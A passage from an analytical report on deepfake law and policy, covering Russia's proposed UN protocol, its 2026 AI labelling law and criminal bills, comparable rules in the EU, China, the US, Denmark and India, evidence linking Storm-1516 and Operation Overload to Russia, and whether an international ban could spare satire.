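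China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 also opposed using AI to spread disinformation, manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. Because it concerns relations between states, it comes closer to a rule against deepfakes made by governments than Ilyichev's proposal does. But it is a political declaration, and the phrase "manipulating public opinion" could cover ordinary criticism.

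India's call for international action on deepfakes came from a much more senior figure than Chernukhin. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI with human oversight, transparency and strict prohibitions on its use for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He did not specify a treaty or a definition either. A year later, the fake of Lavrov gave India and Russia a shared example to cite in any negotiation.

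## How do Russia and other countries regulate deepfakes at home?

Russia is asking the UN for an offence that its own Criminal Code does not contain. Its first AI law, signed in July 2026, makes it optional for people to label what they make with AI. Russian prosecutors have to bring deepfake cases under older laws, including those on fraud, pornography and false information.

### Russia's AI law: a right to label

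The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the law on 8 July 2026. РИА Новости reported that anyone who makes audio or visual material with a large AI model will be able to put a warning on it, in a format agreed with the model's provider. *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), an alert by the Russian law firm Pepeliaev Group, calls this a "right" to include a notice. But companies have duties, according to *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), a summary for the Association of European Businesses. Large websites must give users a way to add the warning, and the owners of AI models must make it possible to embed one in the file.

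The official legal portal published the signed law on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The general provisions of the law, Federal Law No. 243-FZ, took effect on 1 September 2026, but its labelling rules start only on 1 March 2027. AEB notes that the authorities have not yet set specific penalties for breaking them.

According to Pepeliaev Group, the duty applies only to websites that meet four conditions. Users must be able to create personal pages, the information must be in Russian or another language of Russia's peoples, the site must be able to carry advertising aimed at consumers in Russia, and more than 500,000 Russian users must visit it in a day. A media specialist told Известия that even these sites don't have to look for AI content themselves.

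The law also leaves out many tools that can make deepfakes. A model counts as "large" only if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), can serve as a basis for various kinds of software, and suits many different tasks. A face-swapping program does only one task, and many voice-cloning models have far fewer parameters. Even the voluntary scheme doesn't cover people who use these tools, though forgers were unlikely to label their work anyway.

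Earlier drafts required labelling and set rules on who is responsible for what a model produces, but these provisions disappeared from the text in June, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). The Duma rejected a separate bill on compulsory labels the same month because deputies thought it would be hard to implement, the trade site Sostav reported in *Госдума отклонила законопроект об обязательной маркировке ИИ-контента* (2026). In August four deputies proposed another bill, which would require whoever provides access to a large model to mark its output, РИА Новости reported. Парламентская газета added that the bill would cover both new and altered material.

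Some officials want much more regulation. Danil Filippov, deputy head of the Interior Ministry's investigation department, told RAPSI in July that both synthetic and genuine content should carry compulsory labels so that viewers know which they are watching. He also wanted a legal definition of a deepfake and a consent rule that protects a person's face and voice as copyright protects a work. He said the existing rule on personal data does not cover photographs taken from social media and other open sources, which is where a forger would look first.

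The "new rules" on AI that the government announced in September are part of a plan to improve digital literacy, not another AI law. The plan, approved on 7 September, provides for a list of rules on using AI, including ways to check content for signs of a deepfake, РИА Новости reported. The July law may still change. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, called it a framework and said deputies must return to its main provisions before the end of the year, according to the State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026).

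### Russian criminal law

In July deputies from the nationalist party LDPR and two senators introduced a bill to make the use of deepfakes an aggravating circumstance in any crime, Парламентская газета reported. The bill would not create a new offence, but it would allow a judge to give a longer sentence to, for example, a fraudster who had cloned somebody's voice.

The bill's definition of deepfakes covers audiovisual material made with AI that imitates a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. It also covers material showing a person whom AI invented. A clip of an invented bank clerk asking a pensioner for a password would therefore count, even though it impersonates no real person.

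Neither the Russian government nor the Supreme Court was keen on a bill to make the use of deepfakes in crimes an aggravating circumstance. According to Наталья Козлова's report for the government newspaper Российская газета, *В Думу внесен законопроект, по которому дипфейки при совершении преступлений станут отягчающим обстоятельством* (2026), the government replied that other branches of Russian law do not regulate deepfakes, so putting the term into criminal law first would create a substantial risk that courts and police apply it wrongly. The Supreme Court said that few criminal cases involve AI, and preferred to add deepfakes to the definitions of particular crimes, such as fraud.

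The government's objection is good and applies equally to what the Foreign Ministry proposed in Vienna less than five months later. Under a protocol, sixty or more countries would be asked to add to their criminal law a term that Russia's government thought its own courts were not ready for.

Other parts of the Russian state also made proposals. The Justice Ministry suggested punishing deepfake fraud more severely than ordinary deception, according to SecurityLab's *Голос вашей мамы в трубке может быть дипфейком* (2026). The Supreme Court wanted something similar. On 28 July the Investigative Committee, which handles serious crimes, proposed making any use of AI or information technology an aggravating circumstance, Life.ru reported. That would be extremely broad, since most frauds now involve a phone or a computer. *В Госдуму внесли проект об ужесточении наказания за дипфейки* (Ведомости,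 2026) reports that another bill on tougher penalties had reached the Duma by 12 August. There is no sign that any of these proposals had become law by early December.

Existing offences cover some deepfakes. Courts in the Bryansk and Lipetsk regions imposed suspended sentences in the first Russian convictions for making pornography with AI, Известия reported in June.

The strictest Russian rule on AI imitations applies to election campaigns. In April the Duma passed a law under which campaign material may use AI to imitate a person's image or voice only if that person is an adult Russian citizen who has agreed in writing, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Parliament Restricts Use of AI Avatars in Election Campaigns* (2026). Parties may use their own candidates. President Putin apparently signed the law on 2 May, since a www1.ru (2026) article about AI in the Duma elections gives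 that date for a new prohibition. On a literal reading, a candidate can't use an AI caricature of a rival who objects, or of a foreign leader even with consent, whether or not the caricature is labelled.

### Russia's laws on false information

Russia's laws against false information are much harsher than its rules on AI, and they apply regardless of how the falsehood was made. Since March 2019 the Code of Administrative Offences has punished people who knowingly spread false information of public importance as if it were reliable, when it threatens lives, property or public order. The basic fine for an individual is 30,000 to 100,000 roubles, and the Prosecutor General's office can have the material blocked without going to court. The fake Putin address of June 2023 would easily fit this rule, but an open parody should not, because it doesn't pose as a reliable report.

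Article 207.3 of the Criminal Code, in force since 4 March 2022, covers knowingly false information about the Russian armed forces. Parliament extended it later that month to the work of Russian state bodies abroad. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in cases such as those involving hatred or abuse of office, and fifteen if the falsehood has grave consequences. A deepfake in which Lavrov, on a visit abroad, announces a Russian surrender could fall under the article. The clip about India is more doubtful, because the article covers state bodies only when they act to protect Russia's interests or international peace. A prosecutor would have to interpret that condition broadly to cover a rude remark about trade.

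Russia has mostly used the article against people who forged nothing. In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for a livestream about the killings in Bucha, in which he discussed reporting by the BBC. Courts in such cases have generally judged statements false if they contradicted the Defence Ministry's account. This history matters more to the treaty than the AI law does. If the protocol's offence depended on falsity, each member would judge falsity by its own standards, and a Russian request for help over a "fake" might concern accurate journalism.

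### How do other countries do it?

The table compares Russia's law with five others, which between them use four methods: labels, criminal penalties with content removal, a right over one's own likeness, and duties for platforms.

| Law | What triggers it | Who must act | Penalty | Satire and journalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Law 243-FZ | A user chooses to label AI content | Large sites and model owners provide the means | None set yet | No exception needed |
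| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Making synthetic content, or using AI professionally to make a deepfake | The AI system's provider and its professional user | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Satire and art need only an unobtrusive notice; news video has no exception |
| China, labelling measures | Offering or posting AI-generated content | AI services, platforms and users | Whatever other Chinese laws provide | None |
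| US Take It Down Act | Publishing a sexual image without consent | The publisher; platforms after a request | Up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor; civil penalties for platforms | No named exception, but images of adults on matters of public concern are not an offence |
| Denmark, copyright bill | Sharing a realistic imitation of someone without consent | Whoever shares it; platforms after a notice | Removal and compensation, no prison | Satire, parody and social criticism, within limits |
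| India, 2026 rules | Realistic synthetic audio or video | Platforms and AI services | Loss of legal protection for users' posts | None by name; good-faith editing is exempt |

### Labels in the European Union and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the systems' output in a machine-readable form. Anyone who uses such a system to make a deepfake must tell the audience that AI generated or altered the content. In a satirical programme, the notice must not interfere with the audience's enjoyment, so a line at the start would probably be enough.

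The Act defines deepfakes more widely than Russia's pending bill because it covers fake images of events, such as explosions, as well as of people. But its duty to disclose does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, and the whole Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. A student who made a deepfake of Lavrov for fun would probably have no duty under Article 50, and neither would an intelligence service.

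The duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to give providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks; the European Commission had proposed February 2027. Because the rules are so new, a lack of fines would be weak evidence that companies obey them.

China's measures have applied since 1 September 2025 and go further. An AI service must add a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's data. A platform then checks each upload:

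- if it finds the hidden label, it tells viewers that the content is AI-generated;
- if the label is missing but the user says AI made the content, it marks the content as possibly AI-generated;
- if there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected.

A service can provide a file without a visible label if a user asks for one, but it must explain the user's duty to add a label and keep a record of the request for at least six months. Police can use that record to trace the user, which helps them investigate fraud but also makes it harder for satirists to stay anonymous.

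In February 2026 China's internet regulator announced action against more than 13,000 accounts and the removal of more than 540,000 items over missing AI labels. The regulator's own figures are some evidence that it enforces the rule, but they don't show how many unlabelled fakes it missed, or how many of the items were deceptive rather than merely unlabelled.

### Criminal penalties and removal in the United States

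The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, covers only intimate images. Publishing such an image online without the consent of the person shown is now a federal crime, even if the image is an AI forgery that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real picture. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The law covers the sexual deepfakes of adults that Article 16 of the cybercrime convention leaves out.

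Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this. The law protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, and it gives the person who posted the material no appeal, so a cautious platform will remove nearly everything that somebody complains about. That is tolerable for sexual images, few of which have much public value, but it would be a serious problem for political speech.

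In April 2026 a man in Ohio pleaded guilty in what prosecutors described as the first conviction under the Act. The Act would not cover a deepfake of Lavrov insulting India, and no US federal law makes faking a politician's speech a general offence.

### Denmark's right to one's own likeness

Denmark has proposed giving people a right against deepfakes of themselves. In July 2025, its government opened a consultation on a bill to amend the Copyright Act. The bill would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's looks, voice or other personal characteristics without consent, during their lifetime and for fifty years after their death. Victims could demand removal and claim compensation under ordinary Danish rules, but violations would not carry a prison sentence.

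The bill exempts satire, parody and criticism of the powerful, unless the clip is misinformation that seriously threatens other people's rights or interests. A court would have to decide when a parody becomes misinformation. That is difficult too, but at least a judge would decide, rather than a platform with only a few hours to do so.

The Danish bill was supposed to take effect on 31 March 2026. Denmark held a general election a week earlier, and under its constitution unfinished bills lapse at an election. The text is therefore safer to treat as a model than as settled law, and it has no enforcement record.

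The Danish model is attractive for international use because a claim depends on whether the person agreed to the imitation, not on whether the statement is true. Lavrov could use it without any ministry's help, but he would be suing as a private person in a Danish court over a clip shared in Denmark. That falls short of the protection for states that Chernukhin seems to want.

### India's duties for platforms

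India amended its rules for internet platforms in February 2026, with effect from the 20th. The changes cover computer-generated or computer-altered audio and video that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. Services that generate such material must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, attach a permanent record of where the file came from. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, check the answers by technical means and label synthetic material.

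A platform has three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful material after an order from a court or an authorised official. It has two hours, down from 24, if a person complains about a sexual image or an electronic impersonation of themselves. A platform that misses either deadline can lose its "safe harbour", which normally protects it from liability for what users post.

These rules come closest to what the Russian ministry wants. They were already in force when the Lavrov clip spread in November, and a complaint on his behalf could have triggered the two-hour deadline. The police instead opened a case over the person who shared it, perhaps because nobody had complained to the platform in the required form or because the authorities wanted to deter others.

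Two hours is hardly enough time to find the original footage, let alone judge whether a clip is a joke. The rules have no explicit exception for satire, so comedians depend on the platform's goodwill and on how it decides whether a clip is "likely to be perceived" as real.

### What could a treaty borrow?

The best candidate for an international rule is a ban on sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. The United States already punishes this, India gives platforms its shortest deadline for removing such material, and Russian courts have convicted people for AI pornography. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make such sharing a crime by June 2027 where it is likely to cause serious harm. Negotiators could use the American definition almost unchanged.

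A common format for machine-readable labels would also be useful. The EU, China and India each require marks in the file, and one standard would let a platform in Delhi read a label that a service in Shanghai added. Russian law requires only that labelling be possible, so Russia would have to tighten it to comply. States could also agree on a contact point at each large platform for urgent requests, without agreeing on every reason for removal.

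Countries are much less likely to agree on political deepfakes, because their laws differ on what makes one wrongful. Suppose a comedian publishes a realistic clip of a foreign minister, with a notice in the opening titles that it was made with AI. In the EU, the notice satisfies Article 50. Under the Danish bill, a notice would not replace consent, but the exception for satire probably protects the comedian. In India, the minister could complain of impersonation, and in a Russian election campaign the clip would be illegal because he is not a Russian citizen. A treaty that simply banned "malicious" deepfakes would leave these differences in place, and police in different countries would then disagree about whether to help one another.

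Countries also define deepfakes differently. Russia's pending bill covers only material made with AI, while Armenia's April 2026 rules for broadcasters also cover material made with "other digital technologies", according to *Parliament approves regulation of the use of AI in audiovisual media* (Richter, 2026). The wider wording avoids arguments about which software a forger used, but it could include ordinary editing. India exempts editing in good faith for this reason.

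None of these laws is designed to restrain foreign governments, so a treaty that copied them would do no more than the protocol to address deepfakes made by states.

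## What is the evidence that Russia uses deepfakes itself?

Western governments and researchers accuse Russia of sponsoring the conduct it wants to outlaw. There is good evidence that people in Russia make deepfakes for campaigns that serve its foreign policy. There is weaker but substantial evidence that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, has paid for some of them. It is much less clear whether the fakes change opinions or votes.

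### The fake surrender of March 2022

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers placed a deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on a Ukrainian news website. In the video, which lasted about a minute, he seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms, NPR (2022) reported. Hackers also ran messages in the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24 claiming that Zelensky had fled Kyiv, according to the *Russian War Report* (2022) by DFRLab, the digital forensics lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Zelensky called the messages a childish provocation in a video reply.

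Nobody has publicly established who made the video. Ukraine 24 blamed "enemy hackers", according to Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022), and Ukrainian officials had warned for weeks that Russia might spread manipulated videos. DFRLab found that a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel had posted a copy of the file whose metadata gave a creation time two hours before the upload. That may mean the channel was close to the source, but re-saving a video can also reset its creation time. Russia had an obvious motive, but motive alone is weak evidence, as it is for the fake Putin address of 2023, which suited Ukraine.

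### Storm-1516

Researchers have much more evidence about Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for a campaign that has invented scandals about Ukraine and Western politicians since August 2023. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, analysed 77 of the campaign's operations up to 5 March 2025, using its own monitoring and investigations by journalists, universities and fact-checkers. It found that 35 of the operations attacked Ukraine and its leaders, while at least 20 targeted elections in the European Union, France, the United States and Germany. VIGINUM's parent body, the SGDSN, published the results in May 2025.

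The operators have used AI-made voices and faces since at least February 2024, but deepfakes are only part of their method. VIGINUM estimates that more than half of the operations used amateur actors, and gives no figure for the share that used deepfakes. One woman posed as a Cartier employee in New York and accused Zelensky's wife of spending over a million dollars there. She was apparently a student who had lived in St Petersburg. The operators rarely cloned the voices of well-known politicians, but in August 2024 they used fake recordings to link Barack Obama to the attempted assassination of Donald Trump.

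Another deepfake used the face of a private citizen. In an October 2024 video, a man calling himself Matthew Metro appeared to accuse Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, of sexually assaulting him when he was a pupil. A real Matthew Metro had attended the school, and the operators had probably copied his features, perhaps from photographs on social media. The video passed five million views on X in less than 24 hours. A rule that protected only politicians' likenesses would not cover this video, which defamed Walz by impersonating Metro.

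The SGDSN report describes how the stories usually spread. An operator posts a video from a throwaway account that supposedly belongs to a whistle-blower. A foreign news outlet then runs an article about it, often for money, and influencers cite the outlet instead of the account. The news site The South African admitted taking about €620 from an intermediary for an article claiming that Germany would accept 1.9 million Kenyan workers. An American X user said he had received $100 for posting a video of Haitians supposedly voting illegally.

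Storm-1516's output has grown since then. Bloomberg had identified more than 190 invented stories by April 2026, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). The rate in the first quarter of 2026 was twice that of a year earlier. Bloomberg found that the operators process the audio and video with AI, but not every item is a deepfake. Many consist of forged documents or testimony from people who don't exist.

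### How close is the Russian state?

The best-documented participant is John Mark Dougan, a former US police officer who moved to Russia in 2016. VIGINUM linked at least 293 websites to his network, known as CopyCop, by comparing how their owners had registered, configured and used them. Many of the sites pose as local newspapers, and the network almost always helps spread Storm-1516's stories. The evidence linking Dougan to the Russian state depends more heavily on intelligence sources.

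| Alleged link | Who alleges it | What the SGDSN report confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Dougan runs the CopyCop websites | Several research groups | Yes, from technical traces |
| Veterans of the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg troll farm, run Storm-1516 | Microsoft | Strong technical links to the troll farm's network, but not the whole claim |
| The Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, directed and subsidised deepfakes | US Treasury | Close ties to Dougan, but not direct involvement |
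| Yury Khoroshenky, an officer of GRU Unit 29155, funds and coordinates Storm-1516 | A European intelligence service, in documents obtained by the Washington Post | Close ties to Dougan and the think tank, but not direct involvement |

VIGINUM did add some evidence of its own about Khoroshenky. The programme of a 2022 Moscow conference listed a man with a nearly identical name as the think tank's deputy director. Dougan and the think tank's director also took part. Leaked personal data for a Yury Khoroshenky with the same patronymic gave his address as the GRU's headquarters. This is suggestive, but leaked data can be wrong, and VIGINUM could not be sure that the officer had made such a careless mistake.

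On the day the report came out, the French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) went further, describing Storm-1516 as "created by Russia as part of its information war". According to the later *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*, VIGINUM now considers that the GRU runs the campaign. Meduza reported that Ukrainian intelligence had told Bloomberg that Unit 29155 paid for the campaign's servers and AI tools. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has a strong interest in making this claim, but the American and European accounts support the same conclusion.

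In December 2025, the month the European Union sanctioned Dougan, Russia gave him a state medal for his "fight in the information war", according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*. The medal shows that Russia approves of his work, but it does not prove that an official ordered any particular video. The rules of state responsibility would normally require such proof to attribute his videos to the state, since he is outside the government. If a serving GRU officer coordinated the operations, however, the operations are the state's own acts.

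Sympathisers distribute much of the material, including foreign bloggers living in Russia, far-right activists in Germany and accounts that will post anything for a fee. VIGINUM also found that X accounts of the Russian embassies in Britain and South Africa had repeated Storm-1516's stories, as had TASS, RIA Novosti, RT and Sputnik. It thinks most of this was opportunistic, so the diplomats may have believed what they posted, but an embassy's post is an official act regardless of who made the material.

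### Operation Overload

The second large campaign, known as Operation Overload or Matryoshka, mostly impersonates news organisations. CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, and Reset Tech, a London non-profit, investigated it. CheckFirst's summary, *Operation Overload*, reports that they had recorded nearly 600 fakes since September 2024, which used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions.

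*A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, a WIRED article by Gilbert, reports that researchers counted 230 items from the campaign between July 2023 and June 2024 and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025, more than three times as many per month. The later total includes 367 videos, most of which used AI. The operators used tools that are available to anyone. An image detector found a 99 percent likelihood that several pictures of rioting migrants were made with Flux, a German image generator.

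One of the videos is a clear deepfake. Isabelle Bourdon, a researcher at the University of Montpellier, had talked on her university's YouTube channel about winning a prize. The operators laid a clone of her voice over the footage, so that in February 2025 she seemed to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right AfD.

Other AI-made items in the count are not deepfakes. A picture of an imaginary riot shows no real person, and a false BBC report with a synthetic narrator may not either. In the second quarter of 2025, only 7 percent of the campaign's posts on X impersonated individuals such as journalists or academics, while 70 percent impersonated media organisations. These figures come from *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation.

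The campaign also emails its fakes to journalists and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate, apparently because even a debunking brings publicity. CheckFirst recorded over 700 such emails, while Gilbert reports up to 170,000, sent to more than 240 recipients. The larger number may come from assuming that every recipient got every email, since 700 times 240 is 168,000, so it is best read as an upper limit.

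The evidence linking this campaign to the Russian state is weaker than for Storm-1516. ISD identified the campaign's accounts by their creation dates, stolen logos, AI voiceovers and shared networks of bots. Those clues show that the accounts belong together, but not who pays for them. ISD calls the campaign "Russian-aligned", which describes the interests it serves. CheckFirst calls it "Kremlin-linked", a stronger term than those clues alone would justify.

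### Elections in 2026

Hungary held an election in April 2026. Meduza reported that Storm-1516 aimed several dozen items at the country and that its targets included the opposition leader, Péter Magyar. Magyar still defeated Viktor Orbán, the prime minister and one of the European leaders friendliest to Moscow.

Armenia, which held a parliamentary election in June, received even more attention. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 campaigns attributed to Storm-1516 and more than 1,650 posts on X between June 2025 and June 2026. Most attacked the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, with invented stories, such as one about a secret deal to give up territory. These figures measure the campaign as a whole, because DFRLab did not count deepfakes separately.

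Some of the evidence in Armenia is linguistic. Three websites published fluent Armenian articles with stray Russian words in the middle of sentences, including Russian stems with Armenian endings. Machine translation from Russian would explain this. Fifteen sites in a separate group of 18 received an identical image file within 45 minutes of each other, which suggests a central supplier. DFRLab cautions that such traces show coordination but do not by themselves identify the operator.

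In the United States, Storm-1516 spread false claims about three Democratic candidates for the Senate before the November midterms, according to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026). *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) describes 16 Matryoshka videos that combined real footage with altered audio to make Julia Roberts, Sarah Jessica Parker and others seem to tell Americans not to vote for Democrats. The operators also added CNN's logo. Both accounts come from small outlets, so the American evidence for 2026 is weaker than the evidence from Armenia.

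The OECD's *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026) lists deepfakes and manipulated voices aimed at Raphaël Glucksmann, a likely candidate in France's 2027 presidential election. It is a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents.

### Do the fakes change anything?

Thirty of Storm-1516's false claims about France and Germany reached hundreds of millions of viewers, according to *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense* (Huet, Wolf and Maitland, 2026). In Armenia, a sample of 15 campaigns gained 149.5 million views on X but only 175,781 interactions, or about one for every 850 views. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, whether or not anyone reads it.

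The viewers also probably included few people who could vote in Armenia. Ninety-one percent of the posts were in English, and only two of the 15 campaigns had any content in Armenian. DFRLab concluded that the operators mainly wanted to change how outsiders saw the country. If so, the election result would be a poor measure of the campaigns' success.

Operation Overload has been less successful. ISD studied about 300 of its accounts in the second quarter of 2025 and found no substantial engagement from real users. X had removed 73 percent of the sampled posts, and TikTok and Bluesky had each removed more than 90 percent. Gilbert reported that 13 TikTok accounts drew three million views that spring, but some of the campaign's TikTok accounts had more likes than views, a common sign of bots.

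AI seems to have made these campaigns easier to run, but not more convincing. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the network analysis company Graphika, found that AI had increased the speed and scale of several campaigns, including CopyCop and Overload, but quality stayed low and few real users engaged. VIGINUM, by contrast, found that many Storm-1516 stories had become highly visible. The difference is probably due to how the content was distributed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that the popularity of the accounts that posted AI-generated content mattered more than the use of AI. A fake that gets few readers on an obscure website can reach many more if an account with 600,000 followers shares it.

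The stories sometimes reach people in power. While explaining why he opposed more aid to Ukraine, JD Vance, then a senator, repeated a false claim from 2023 that Zelensky's associates had bought two yachts for $75 million, Meduza reported. He had opposed more aid since 2022, so the story gave him an argument for a position he already held. The case also shows that a fake can succeed without imitating a politician's face or voice.

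No study has shown that a Russian deepfake changed an election result. The best research on votes concerns an older campaign without deepfakes, the Internet Research Agency's activity on Twitter in 2016. Gregory Eady and colleagues compared the Twitter feeds of nearly 1,500 Americans with their survey answers before and after that year's election. In 2023, they reported no meaningful relationship between seeing the agency's posts and changes in attitudes or voting. That result doesn't establish what a realistic video would do just before a close vote in a smaller country, but it does put the burden of proof on people who claim a large effect. VIGINUM itself called the real impact of Storm-1516 difficult to estimate.

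### Russian denials and counter-charges

Russia denies interfering in other countries' elections. In November 2024, American intelligence agencies blamed Russian actors for the video of Haitians supposedly voting illegally in Georgia, one of VIGINUM's 77 cases. The Russian Embassy in Washington said the accusation was baseless and that it had received no proof, and called talk of Russian plots slander for use in domestic politics. The complaint about proof is partly fair, because governments rarely publish the intelligence behind such statements. It is weaker against VIGINUM's report, which lists each operation with its date and, in most cases, an archived copy.

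Russia's main counter-charge is that the West and Ukraine spread the fakes. Zakharova has repeatedly made this charge without producing a deepfake that investigators have traced to a Western government. Storm-1516 has invented evidence for similar claims. In April 2024 it released a video in which a supposed insider described a CIA troll farm in Kyiv that was working against Trump. VIGINUM noted that American intelligence judged the voice to be synthetic.

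Western governments have run covert campaigns too. In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, removed a network of fake accounts that promoted American interests in Central Asia and the Middle East, and linked it to people associated with the US military. Some of the accounts used AI-generated faces of people who did not exist, which were deceptive but were not deepfakes of real people. Russia can fairly say that its rivals also need a rule.

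Another Russian response is to cast doubt on inconvenient footage. In September 2026, when Russia held parliamentary elections, the Telegram channel Voyna s Feykami ("War on Fakes") posted an AI-generated clip of Leonardo DiCaprio, with six fingers, stuffing a ballot box. Meduza's *A six-fingered Leonardo DiCaprio and the creature from Ridley Scott’s ‘Alien’* (2026) reports that a voice-over warned that videos of election violations might be AI-made. Such videos can be AI-made, but the warning also gives officials a way to dismiss genuine recordings of fraud.

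### Does this record discredit the proposal?

Russia's intelligence service appears to pay for deepfakes. This apparent hypocrisy is evidence about the government's motives for seeking a ban, but it does not show whether a ban would be a good rule. A state may want to restrain its rivals even if it must also restrain itself, and it may benefit from deepfakes while fearing their use by others.

The ban on biological weapons is a useful comparison. In 1971 the Soviet Union and the United States submitted identical drafts of the treaty. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. The ban was still right, and few people now think other countries should have refused it because the Soviet Union helped write it. But it had no inspectors, and the Soviet programme continued for well over a decade.

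The proposed protocol on deepfakes has a similar weakness, because it would leave prosecution to each member. Suppose Russia and France both join, and a Russian citizen in Moscow makes a deepfake of Glucksmann for the GRU. France requests extradition, but Russia's constitution forbids it to extradite its own citizens. If Russia refused for that reason alone, the cybercrime convention would require it to refer the case to its own prosecutors if France asked. But it wouldn't have to convict anyone, and the decision would fall to officials of the state that had ordered the video.

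French prosecutors, by contrast, would probably charge a Frenchman who made a malicious deepfake of Lavrov. The treaty would then restrain private forgers in countries with independent courts much more than forgers who work for a government. This is a serious objection to the protocol, and it applies to Russia and any other state that sponsors such campaigns.

A criminal offence could still apply to some of the helpers, such as paid posters in America and amateur actors in Paris, where governments might prosecute those who knew what they were spreading. It would be hard to enforce against Simeon Boikov, the pro-Russian activist who paid for the Haitian video to be posted, according to the X user who posted it. Boikov has lived in the Russian consulate in Sydney since December 2022, and Australian police can't enter it without Russia's consent.

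Russia's record is therefore a better reason to change the proposal than to reject it. Other governments could propose a clause that forbids states to make, order or pay for deepfakes of one another's officials and candidates. Refusing would be awkward for Russia, because its own 2023 outline for an information security treaty included a promise not to interfere in other states' affairs. Russia could also accept the clause and keep denying every link to Storm-1516, and the dispute would then be about proof. Russia has long insisted that accusations against states in this field should be substantiated, and the published evidence on Storm-1516 comes much closer to that standard than anything the ministry has offered about the fakes of Lavrov.

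## Could an international ban be enforced without punishing lawful speech?

A narrow ban could work against some private forgers, provided they live in countries with cooperative police and independent courts. A ban on "malicious" deepfakes, the word Ilyichev used in Vienna, would be much riskier because each government could decide for itself what is malicious. Even with better wording, prosecutors would often struggle to prove that a clip is fake or to find the person who made it.

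### Which clips would be malicious?

Suppose a comedian uses AI to make a video of Lavrov singing an apology to Ukraine, and labels it as satire. Suppose also that an activist adds false English subtitles to a real speech so that Lavrov seems to insult India, and that a fraudster phones a pensioner in her grandson's cloned voice and asks for money.

| Clip | AI imitation of a person? | Meant to deceive? | Likely harm | Covered by a ban on "malicious" deepfakes? |
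|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled satire | Yes | No | Ridicule | Yes, if "malicious" includes hostile |
| Real speech, false subtitles | No | Yes | Possibly a diplomatic quarrel | No |
| Cloned voice used for fraud | Yes | Yes | Lost money | Yes, but so do fraud laws |

Such a ban could therefore punish the comedian, would miss the activist and would add little against the fraudster.

"Malicious" can mean hostile or dishonest. Satire is often hostile, so only the intent to deceive separates a comedian from a forger, and that intent becomes harder to judge once other people share the clip. In July 2024 the American YouTuber Christopher Kohls published a mock campaign advert in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice ridiculed her record. He labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without the label. California passed a law against deceptive election deepfakes that September. Kohls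 sued, and within weeks a federal judge blocked most of the law because it restricted too much protected speech.

A fair rule would judge each person who publishes a clip by what that person knew and intended. A comedian who labels a deepfake would not be responsible if a stranger removed the label. The rule also would not punish people who are fooled, as Prashant Bhushan may have been when he shared the fake of Lavrov.

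The offence also has to specify the harm. Embarrassing a minister can't be enough, because accurate reporting does that too. There is also little reason to treat a lie as worse just because AI produced it. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an Irish experiment in which deepfakes made by an undergraduate reduced viewers' willingness to vote for the politicians they targeted, but did not consistently do more damage than the same falsehoods in plain text. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler) notes that other misleading videos, such as crude edits and real footage in a false context, are more common than deepfakes.

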